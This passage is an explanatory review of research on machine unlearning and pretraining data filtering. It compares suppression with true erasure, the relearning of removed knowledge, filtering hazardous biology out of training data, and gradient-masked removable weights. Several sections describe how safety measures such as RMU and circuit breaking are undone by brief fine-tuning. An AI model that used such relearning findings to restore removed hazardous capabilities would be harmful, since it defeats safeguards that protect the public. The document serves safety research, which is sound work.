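Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tracked the weights of two-layer networks as forgotten knowledge returned. They trained the networks on logical formulas. A typical formula has 16 true-or-false inputs in four groups of four, and the correct answer is "yes" if every input in at least one group is true. Each group is called a *clause* and represents one piece of knowledge. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, had already shown how to read the clauses in such networks directly from the weights, even though different clauses share neurons.

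Kodama and colleagues made networks unlearn one or two clauses while still detecting the rest. One method was gradient ascent. In another, they trained the network further on the target clause and subtracted the resulting change in weights, called a *task vector*, from the original weights. In a third, distillation, a new network with random starting weights learned to imitate the old one on data without the target clause.

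The table shows the median number of retraining rounds before a network again detected the forgotten clause at least 80% of the time. The limit was 60 rounds.

| Unlearning method | Retrained on the target | Retrained on other clauses | Did not recover from other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | never | 100% |

The other clauses contained no information about the target, so the target must have survived both gradient ascent and the task vector. The weights are consistent with this, since the pattern for the forgotten clause pointed in almost the same direction after either method as it had before.

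Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for its return. The erasure might have been so shallow that almost any small, random movement of the weights could undo it. Or the clauses might share features, so that practising the others pushes the weights back towards where they started. To decide between random drift and reversal, they compared two changes for each neuron and clause. Let $d_0$ be the change that would restore the original weights exactly, and $d_f$ the change that retraining made. The *parallel fraction* is the share of $d_f$'s length that lies along $d_0$:

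$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert} = \frac{|d_f \cdot d_0|}{\lVert d_f \rVert\, \lVert d_0 \rVert}.$$

For example, if $d_0$ is $(0.3, 0.4)$, a change of $(0.06, 0.08)$ has a parallel fraction of 1 and a change of $(0.08, -0.06)$ has a fraction of 0. These vectors had four to eight entries, and random changes to vectors of that size would have an average fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4. The averages were between 0.96 and 1.00 after a task vector and retraining on unrelated clauses, and between 0.77 and 0.99 after gradient ascent.

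Random drift can't easily explain such high fractions, but they are weaker evidence of reversal than they look. The measure ignores sign, so a change that moves the weights further from the original also counts as parallel. Because the inputs within a clause play interchangeable roles, training may tend to raise or lower their weights together. The erasure and the retraining would then lie along the same line even if the retraining didn't reverse the erasure.

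The return of the clauses themselves is better evidence of direction. Recovery was also easier when clauses shared some inputs, as the shared-feature explanation predicts. The proportion of gradient-ascent networks that failed to recover fell from 54% to 17%, and the median recovery time for the task vector fell from 14 rounds to 6.

The distilled networks look like real removal because they were never trained on the target. But they also failed to recover it when the retraining data included the target along with all the other clauses. They may resist retraining partly because they have difficulty learning any additional clause.

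### A planted secret

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used a transformer with about 810,000 weights that predicts text one character at a time. They planted a sentence containing a secret number in its training text, and the model learned to complete the sentence with a probability of 1.000. One edit lowered that probability to 3.5 in a million without making the model worse at predicting other text. After the edit, a linear probe on the activations could still distinguish the secret's prompt from a control prompt every time.

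Rupa and Andy then trained edited models on the secret itself until its probability passed 0.9. Recovery took one step after an edit to the value matrix, which determines what information an attention head passes on. It took two steps after an edit to the embeddings, the same number the unedited model needed, and three after an edit to the feedforward layers, where the model processes each position separately.

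They conclude that a secret that returns in one step "was not removed". The fast return fits suppression but doesn't prove it, because this training supplied the secret and the comparison lacks a model that had never learned it. The baseline is also strange because the unedited model already completed the secret almost perfectly. The secret's probability never rose above 0.26% when they instead trained the edited model on ordinary background text for 50 steps. This result differs from the one for the logical clauses, perhaps because the background text made little use of the edited part of the model.

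The perfect probe score is also weak evidence. With only one secret, the probe could succeed by recognising any difference between the two prompts, and Rupa and Andy call the score "saturated by construction". Their stronger experiment used nine memorised prompts and nine controls, and tested the probe on prompts it had not seen. They trained the model to imitate a second model that had never memorised any fixed completions. The first model's recall fell to almost nothing, but the probe still scored 92.2% on it, compared with at most 66.1% on the second model. This distillation started from the model that had memorised the completions, whereas Kodama and colleagues started from random weights, which may explain why this one left a trace.

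That trace shows which prompts the model had once memorised, but not necessarily the text that followed them. Deeb and Roger count a fact as still in the weights only if the answer can be recovered from them. In a separate experiment on Pythia-70M, a small pretrained model, Rupa and Andy deleted the direction that their probe read, and the model still recited its memorised texts almost as well as before. So a probe may be reading something that contributes little to recall.

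Probe results can also be misleading for image classifiers. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made a classifier forget one of ten classes by training it on random labels. The classifier never predicted that class again, but a probe still identified 92.5% of the class's images. A probe also identified 77.4% of them in a classifier retrained from scratch without that class, presumably because features learned from other images were enough to recognise it.

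### What carries over to large models

Zephyr kept its MMLU score when RMU blocked its hazardous biology knowledge, and the networks with A and B show that this is possible even with fully shared representations. But they can't show how much Zephyr's representations overlap. Each of those networks has only 144 weights and biases, and its hidden layer stayed fixed during the cleanest suppression. Its features are mostly unrelated, whereas subjects in a language model support one another and probably overlap to varying degrees. RMU also changes activations inside the model, while the suppression in the small networks lowered a bias at the output. Elhage and colleagues warned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their own networks.

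Planted secrets may also differ from knowledge a model acquires in its main training. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a secret, a probe that recognised naturally memorised text did no better than chance on the secret at nearly every layer.

In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) proved that, whatever the size of the network, two models can give the same outputs on a set of inputs and still diverge after one training step on their output layers. As in Dolgova and Stich's linear regression, the effect of a step on other examples depends on inner products, here between the examples' representations, and these can differ between two models whose outputs agree. An unlearned model can therefore match the outputs of one that never saw the forgotten data, then diverge from it after both are trained a little further.

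In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the closest evidence of the same kind of suppression in larger models. They made language models with 3 billion weights unlearn facts about celebrities, and estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. If unlearning had erased the facts, the neurons that supported the answer should have lost their influence. For most methods, the larger change was that other neurons began to push against the answer, much as the lowered bias pushes against B. Penalising this opposing influence during unlearning also made the facts harder to bring back, which supports suppression as the explanation. But the estimate measures only the effect of small changes to one neuron at a time, so it can't show that the original knowledge was fully intact.

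## Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed most text about hazardous biology from a training collection, trained language models from scratch on what remained, and compared them with a model trained on the full collection. Filtering differs from a lesion because it doesn't damage an existing model. It avoids the problem of suppression, since a model can't suppress facts it never learned, and it uses no retain term to train the model to keep its general ability. If a filtered model reasons as well as the unfiltered one, it didn't need hazardous biology to learn to reason and doesn't need it to reason after training.

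### How the filters worked

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion were split evenly between web pages and more specialised material, mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and worked instructions.

The filter began with a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from the WMDP biology forget set, such as "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". It flagged any document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. An optional second stage passed the flagged documents to a small classifier so that harmless ones could be kept. The researchers set the classifier to discard a document if it rated any part as more than about 1% likely to be relevant.

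The "strong filter" used only the list throughout training and discarded every document the list flagged. The "weak filter" did the same in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The two filtered models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training.

Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. On a test collection, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The proportion was probably much lower in the real training data, because relevant documents made up over a third of the test collection and are far rarer on the web. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to discard only documents it rated above 50%, it removed 0.94% of the main training data. If roughly that share of the data was relevant, about eight in nine of the documents the list removed were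 harmless. Even with the classifier, the filter discarded a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting computer code from copying.

### Multiple-choice and cloze questions

The original WMDP biology questions are a poor measure of what a model has stored, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the answer options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three got right, leaving 868.

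They also tested the models on 1,076 questions in a *cloze* format. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer after the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. Because the options never appeared together, the model couldn't compare them or eliminate the odd one out.

The table also includes two methods that the team applied to the finished, unfiltered model. *Circuit breaking*, which resembles RMU, trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. The second method combines circuit breaking with *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs the activations during training to bring back the unwanted answers and teaches the model to resist. The scores are percentages from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the team released the models.

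| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 76.5 | 45.8 | 50.5 |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 76.2 | 51.9 | 54.9 |

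Random guessing scores 25% in both WMDP formats. On cloze questions, the weak filter removed 84% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, and the strong filter removed all of it. On multiple-choice questions, the weak filter removed only 50% of the margin and the strong filter only 42%.

The filtered models' remaining margin over chance on the multiple-choice questions probably comes mostly from clues in the answer options. Dropping the 405 questions that were easiest to guess did not remove every clue. The published totals imply that the three models used to find those questions still scored between 27% and 34% on the other 868 when given only the options. The filtered models did barely better when given the questions as well.

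A failed experiment supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues mixed in biology papers that another model had rewritten to contain false information, hoping to lower the scores further, but the scores often rose. The false papers couldn't have taught the models correct facts, but the researchers suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. The cloze score is therefore the better measure of stored knowledge, and by that measure the filtered models had almost none.

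Circuit breaking did better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, even though it leaves the facts in the weights. This may be because scrambling the activations also stops a model from using clues in the answer options, whereas a filtered model can still read the options and make a sensible guess.

### General ability and ordinary biology

The weak filter lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points and the strong filter by 1.7. Even the larger drop may be noise. EleutherAI also released models from the end of the main phase, before training on the specialised material. At that point, the model filtered with the list alone scored 43.5% on MMLU, and the unfiltered one scored 42.8%. A third model, which had lost less text because the classifier kept some of what the list flagged, scored 41.0%. If removing more text lowered the score, the model filtered with the list alone should have scored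 lower than the third model.

The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score dropped from 63.0% to 47.1% during the final phase of training, so the score is very sensitive to the mixture of texts. The weak filter's seven-point gain on that test therefore doesn't show that ignorance of hazardous biology helps, either.

These results are good evidence that a model can acquire ordinary language ability without learning hazardous biology. They are weaker evidence about reasoning because, unlike the GSM8K mathematics problems, none of these benchmarks requires a long chain of steps. PIQA has questions about everyday physical situations, and MMLU mostly tests academic knowledge. In HellaSwag the model picks the plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage.

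The unfiltered model had also learned little hazardous biology. It beat guessing by only 11 points on the cloze questions (about 122 of 1,076), because the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the original benchmark. Its reasoning could hardly have depended on so little knowledge. A larger model that had learned the subject well would be a harder test.

To measure ordinary biology, O'Brien and colleagues tested MMLU's high-school and college biology questions separately. They plot the results without printing the scores, and describe the effects on general performance, which includes these questions, as minor. A loss in two subjects would hardly change the MMLU average. They left MMLU's virology questions out of the biology group because these overlap with WMDP. But virology is the subject that RMU damaged most, and a filter that discards most pages about coronaviruses and vaccines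 has probably removed much of textbook virology too. The results therefore don't show whether a model can lose hazardous virology and keep ordinary virology.

The comparison also reflects the text that replaced what was filtered out, because the filtered models saw as many tokens as the unfiltered one. In the main phase, they repeated a little of the remaining data. In the final phase, the weak filter replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science about the same. The extra text could have compensated for a small loss of general ability.

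### Teaching the filtered models what they missed

If the facts are absent, a filtered model should have to learn them like any other new material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the papers in the WMDP biology forget set, the source of the test questions, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but remained below the unfiltered one. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of the study, the circuit-breaking models returned to about the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training.

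Three hundred million tokens is less than 0.06% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that it isn't very much. Someone able to run this further training could easily run it for longer, although good texts on the subject may be hard to collect. O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering resists further training, but they don't expect it to withstand an unlimited amount.

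Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text more clearly distinguishes models that lack knowledge from models that suppress it. It quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' WMDP scores. Earlier relearning experiments lacked this control. Doshi and Stickland's unlearned models regained biology knowledge from general web text, but they might have learned it afresh. Models that had never learned the subject gained nothing measurable from broadly similar text, which makes that explanation less likely. However, the two studies used different texts and questions.

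In the published version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned the weakly filtered model on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier rated most relevant. This raised the WMDP scores less than fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. Even these documents apparently contained fairly little of the knowledge needed for the test, though O'Brien and colleagues expect that access to all the removed text would narrow the gap.

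Slow learning doesn't prove that knowledge is absent. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and also applied gradient ascent to medical text at intervals during the original training. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-weight model then needed over 20 times as many tokens of such papers as a model trained with filtering alone. A model can't know less about medicine than one that has seen hardly any medical text, so the gradient ascent must have made the subject harder to learn. Some of the durable forgetting achieved by unlearning methods could have the same cause. Researchers could check this by measuring how fast a filtered model of the same kind learns the material.

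### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them when they were in the prompt. The team took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer.

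The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book questions. With the abstract, they did much better, almost matching the unfiltered model. Clues in the answer options can't explain the improvement, because the same options hadn't helped without the abstract. So the models could read a technical passage on a subject mostly omitted from their training and find the answer in it. The language model edited by loss curvature also answered better from a source than from memory, but it had learned the facts before the edit and might have kept traces of them.

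It's less certain how much inference this took. Suppose an abstract reports that an enzyme works best at 37 degrees. A question about the best temperature requires only finding the number, but a question about what happens at 90 degrees also requires knowing that heat destroys most enzymes. O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that would be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, which suggests that most were of the first kind. But they also asked Claude for questions that need "solid background knowledge", so the set may contain both. They don't report results by difficulty. The experiment is strong evidence that comprehension survives without the stored facts, and moderate evidence that short inferences do too. It doesn't test whether a filtered model could combine several new facts into a longer argument.

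EleutherAI suggests that the gap remains because the model performs best when it can use both the passage and its own knowledge. If so, comprehension depends a little on stored facts, as it does for a person reading outside their field. The gap may also come from the harmless biology that the filters removed.

When the team added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models tended not to answer questions even with the abstract in the prompt. So circuit breaking must interfere with reading about the subject as well as recalling it. This supports the suspicion that methods such as RMU cause a breakdown whenever the subject comes up. The breakdown was again reversible, since all the models, including those with circuit breaking, could answer from the abstracts after fine-tuning on the papers.

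### Developing without a subject

A model that has never learned a subject may end up organised differently from one that learns it and then loses it. Similarly, in people blind from birth, parts of the brain that normally process vision come to respond to touch and sound, so their abilities are a poor guide to what an adult would lose if the same areas were damaged. In a filtered model, the weights that would have stored virology can serve other purposes. The model might also learn from chemistry or medicine some general skill that an ordinary model learns partly from virology.

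Filtering therefore shows that general ability can develop without hazardous biology, but not that the two are separate in a model that has learned both. An ordinary model might use some of the same weights for reasoning and virology, so destroying those weights would harm both. Yoon, Jun and No claim that faithful unlearning should match a model retrained without the data, which is roughly what the filtered model is. Its nearly unchanged MMLU score suggests that, at this scale, faithful unlearning of hazardous biology would not require a large loss of general knowledge. The score does not show whether any method can achieve this in a model already trained on the data.

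### Filtering by AI developers

Results from AI developers broadly agree, although their filters have not always removed as much. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut the model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. Because the model kept two thirds of that above-chance accuracy, this result is weaker evidence than the cloze results in *Deep Ignorance* about what a model can do without the hazardous knowledge.

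More precise filters should make such comparisons easier to interpret. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless texts. This removed medical knowledge with less loss of biology knowledge than removing whole documents did. Filtering also affected medical knowledge more in their larger models, the largest of which had 1.8 billion weights. The small Wikipedia models in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) show the trade-off in removing whole documents, because the stricter of two biology filters also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

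OpenAI's position is less clear. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. But O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a thread of online posts, mentions negative results from OpenAI that are hard to reconcile with the positive ones, and calls for more transparent research.

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. When the prompt included examples of compliance with harmful requests, the filtered model scored 0.85 on a scale of harmful compliance, and the unfiltered one scored 0.67. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specific scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise information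 and can arise without such documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

### Inferring what the data left out

A more fundamental objection, raised in a reply to O'Brien's thread, is that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very clever. A model that understood the rest of biology and chemistry should be able to work out much of what it had missed. Knowledge would then be hard to exclude because it is connected to everything else.

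The best evidence for the objection comes from models trained on DNA or protein sequences rather than text. Developers often filter the training data for these models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the data for Evo 2 exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the data for ESM3-open exclude a large set of viral proteins. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes BioRiskEval, a set of tests for whether a model still has the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove.

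Wei and colleagues found that the excluded knowledge was partly recoverable. After brief further training on related sequences, Evo 2 could predict sequences from the excluded group about as well as it predicted some of the harmless ones in its original data. Even without further training, linear probes on its inner layers could predict some properties of excluded viruses as well as a model trained on unfiltered data could. They conclude that in some cases filtering the data had not kept the knowledge out of the model.

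That conclusion goes further than the probe results support. A probe trained on examples from the excluded group may be learning the answer itself, using features that the model acquired from other organisms, as a probe did with the image classifier that Gao and colleagues retrained without one class. The unfiltered comparison model was also of a different kind and less than a tenth the size, so matching it doesn't show that filtering had no effect. The predictions were also poor. For mutation effects, the correlation was around 0.2, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation.

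Sequence models can probably infer filtered-out material more easily than language models can. Related organisms share much of their genetic material through common descent, so a model that has learned one group has already learned a good deal about its relatives. Many WMDP questions ask for particular experimental findings, which can't be deduced from general biology. A language model might infer general principles without learning these findings. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't distinguish questions that a good biologist could work out from those that a biologist would have to look up. Its filtered models were also too weak to work out very much, so their results are only slight evidence that a stronger model would fail to infer the missing material.

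## Training models in which biology can be cut out

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a method between filtering and unlearning. The researchers trained small language models on English Wikipedia but confined what the models learned from biology articles to a few weights chosen in advance, which they set to zero after training. Another team then used the same training method to make six models in which biology was separate from other subjects to different degrees, unlearned biology in each, and measured the damage. Most earlier studies had to infer entanglement from the damage, but this team could vary the entanglement and see whether the damage changed.

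### Reserving weights for biology

The models had 254 million weights in 16 layers. Each layer had 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. The researchers reserved one head and 64 hidden units in every layer for biology, about 1.7% of the model's weights. They used Wikipedia's topic classifier to identify biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens.

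The method is called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Let $b$ be the biology weights, $o$ all the other weights, $L(b, o)$ the loss on some text and $\eta$ the size of a training step. In simplified form, the new values after each step are:

| Text | Biology weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | $b - \eta\,\nabla_b L(b, o)$ | no change |
| A random 10% of other articles | no change | $o - \eta\,\nabla_o L(0, o)$ |
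| The remaining 90% of other articles | $b - \eta\,\nabla_b L(b, o)$ | $o - \eta\,\nabla_o L(b, o)$ |

The model uses all its weights to predict a biology article, but training on it updates only the biology weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers temporarily set the biology weights to zero, so the loss is $L(0, o)$. This trains the model to predict ordinary text without them. Otherwise it might come to rely on the biology weights for history or geography, and lose some of its ability in those subjects when the researchers later set the weights to zero to remove biology.

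A model that has just had parts removed may give biology words unreasonably low probabilities, which would exaggerate how much it has forgotten. The researchers therefore trained one small correction for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss. They did the same for the filtered models.

### What the cut removed

The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

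Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into differences in training compute. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve, $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, relating the loss $\ell$ to the training compute $C$, to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach a given loss. The table shows each model's shortfall in compute. A shortfall of 99% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1% of the compute.

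| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Cutting out biology reduced performance on general subjects as much as using about 5% less training compute would, or 6% according to another passage in the same paper. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on this text because more of their training was on it.

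These small percentages are rough. Removing 3.7% of the text makes room for only 3.8% more of everything else, so extra text alone can't easily explain the weak filter's 10% gain. Biology may have been taking up capacity that other subjects could use. The conversion from loss to compute may also be accurate only to within several percentage points, which would make SGTM's 5% compute penalty uncertain too.

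The weak filter's model had a small shortfall of 7% on adjacent subjects, even though the filter removed no articles labelled as medicine or chemistry. The model trained on slightly more of these articles than the ordinary model did, yet it predicted them worse, while its predictions on general subjects improved. Training on biology had apparently helped the ordinary model learn medicine and chemistry, perhaps through shared concepts or just through shared vocabulary, such as the names of proteins.

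SGTM damaged the model's knowledge of adjacent subjects more than the weak filter did, but some of this may be what the researchers wanted. Each article had only one label, so an article about the immune system might be labeled medicine but contain a lot of biology. A method that removed biology thoroughly would make the model worse at predicting such an article. The researchers point out that SGTM kept more adjacent knowledge than the strict filter while removing more biology. But the loss was averaged over whole articles, so it can't show whether the model lost the biology in medical articles or some of the medicine.

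The cut raised the loss moderately on many biology tokens. A superficial removal might have made a few tokens extremely unlikely and left the rest unchanged, so this suggests that the result was not an artifact of the measure. The researchers also found much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with articles on military subjects, which suggests that the result was not specific to biology.

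### How much biology there was to remove

The model's 99% shortfall on biology relative to an ordinary model overstates the effect of the cut, because the shortfall was already 85% beforehand. The model had learned biology badly, probably because biology articles could update only 1.7% of its weights.

A looser version of SGTM gives better evidence that a model can learn biology and then lose it. This version reserved 256 hidden units per layer and let biology articles also update some shared weights, including the embeddings that represent each token. Before the cut, the model had a shortfall of 30% on biology and 3% on adjacent subjects, and it did slightly better than the ordinary model on general subjects. After the cut, its biology shortfall rose to 88%. The cut therefore removed most of what the model had learned about biology, though somewhat less thoroughly than filtering would have.

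The two versions seem to show a trade-off. When the researchers isolated biology more strictly, they could remove it better, but the model learned it less well. Some sharing evidently helped the model learn.

### How quickly biology comes back

The filtered models also serve as a baseline for relearning, since they had learned very little biology. The researchers trained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the ordinary model. They did the same with a copy of the ordinary model that had unlearned biology with RMU.

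| Model | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM after the cut | 350 | 92 million |

The Wikipedia collection contains about 137 million tokens of biology. To catch up, the strictly filtered model had to be trained on the equivalent of two-thirds of that text, while the RMU model needed a tenth of it. The RMU model must have kept most of its knowledge of biology, because a model starting with almost none could not have caught up on so little text. The SGTM model relearned biology as slowly as the strictly filtered model did.

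A model that is worse at everything may also relearn more slowly. To check for this, the researchers compared SGTM with filtered models from earlier in training, when their loss on general subjects matched SGTM's. SGTM still needed about as many steps to relearn as the weakly filtered model. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which the researchers take as a sign that the cut removed some biology only superficially.

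This comparison used the strict version of SGTM, which had learned little biology before the cut. Its slow relearning therefore shows that little biology had reached the remaining 98% of the weights. It doesn't show that cutting out well-learned biology would work as well.

### Absorption of unlabelled text

Topic labels miss some biology, such as an explanation of evolution in an article about a naturalist's life. With SGTM, unlabelled text can update every weight, but the biology in it seems to end up mostly in the biology weights. Once these weights have begun to specialise, they respond more strongly to other biology text, so that text tends to update them too. Researchers call this *absorption*.

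*Beyond Data Filtering* tests absorption in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. The researchers knew the correct label for every story and could choose how many labels to withhold. They measured how strongly each story would update each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish stories mainly updated the Spanish weights even without a label, and English stories mainly updated the others.

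They also measured how much Spanish escaped into the rest of the model. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the cut, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. The *leakage* was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

With filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text that the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

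However, Spanish and English share few words, so they are easier to tell apart than biology and medicine. The size of the updates doesn't fully explain the result, because the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages yet learned little Spanish. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

In a larger study, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found the benefit with real subjects. They added small removable modules to models with 800 million weights, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When only half of the training data had labels, filtered models still learned the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does with 85% of its training, compared with 60% for models with their modules removed. They attribute the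 difference to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly.

### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, instead used SGTM to test whether entanglement causes collateral damage. They needed models that differed in entanglement but had learned from the same text, so they trained six models of the same size on Wikipedia, starting with ordinary training and using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They never set the biology weights to zero in any of these models.

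To check that the models really differed, they turned each test article into a single vector by averaging the activations in the final layer. The articles on each subject then form a cloud of points, and clouds that are further apart, compared with their own width, indicate less entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues used three measures:

- The *variance entanglement score* compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between them.
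- *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares the clouds' average positions after a transformation that makes differences in shape count too.
- The *sliced Wasserstein distance* projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points of one would have to move to match the other.

On all three measures, biology moved further from other subjects as the share of SGTM increased. The largest jump was between 40% and 60%, so the three models at or below 40% formed a more entangled group than the three at or above 60%.

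SGTM treated general and adjacent subjects alike, so they served as a control. Their representations also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as those of biology and general subjects. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption is again the cause. Medical articles contain unlabelled biology, which would pull their representations away from those of articles about sport or geography.

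They then unlearned biology in every model with three methods: RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation. Weighted gradient ascent adds a retain term to gradient ascent and concentrates the ascent on the biology tokens that the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on general subjects, without using the biology text, while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values.

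For each method, Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings, repeated each five times, and plotted the damage to general subjects against the amount of forgetting. They compared the curves at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5.

| Method | General damage in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled models | Exceptions |
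|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | none |
| RMU | about 4 times | the 20% model did as well as the less entangled group |
| Weight divergence regularisation | about 1.3 times | the margins of error overlap |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest result. At every level of forgetting, it did the most general damage to the model trained without SGTM, and the six curves formed the same two groups as the entanglement measures. The fourfold difference under RMU matters less in practice, because even in the most entangled model RMU did only about a hundredth as much general damage as weight divergence regularisation.

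Adjacent subjects were a harder test because none of the methods trained on them. With weighted gradient ascent, the most entangled model again suffered about four times as much damage. Weight divergence regularisation also produced the expected order, though the margins of error overlapped. RMU produced no clear order. Wybitul and colleagues think the damage was too small to rank the models, which is plausible but leaves open whether entanglement affects how much RMU damages the subjects closest to its target.

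### Whether entanglement caused the damage

This experiment rules out two alternative explanations that complicated earlier work. Su and colleagues found more damage to texts closer to the forget set, but those texts also differed in vocabulary and length. Other researchers compared unlearning methods that differed in many ways at once. Wybitul and colleagues used the same texts and methods for all six models, so any systematic difference in damage must come from the models themselves.

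But the models differed in more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. They probably also differed in how well they knew biology. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a model trained entirely with SGTM learned the subject badly, and the models trained partly with SGTM may also have learned it less well. Poorly learned material may be easier to remove, as it was in Bullinaria's small networks, and removing it might do less harm elsewhere even if it were just as entangled. Wybitul and colleagues measured changes from each model's own starting loss, which makes the curves comparable but doesn't remove any difference in how well the models knew biology.

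SGTM also trains a model to work without its biology weights. This training might help the model work better when unlearning disrupts those weights, whatever its representations look like. Whether this is a separate explanation depends on how entanglement is defined. If entanglement includes shared weights and pathways, a model that can work without its biology weights is less entangled by definition. If it means only that the clouds of activations overlap, this training is another possible cause.

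The sudden change between 40% and 60% gives some support to entanglement as the cause. With weighted gradient ascent, the damage fell at the same point where the clouds moved apart. A cause that grew steadily with the amount of SGTM would probably have reduced the damage steadily too. But some other property could have changed suddenly at the same point. Chance differences in training could also have affected the grouping, because there was only one model at each level and the five repeats account only for chance differences in unlearning.

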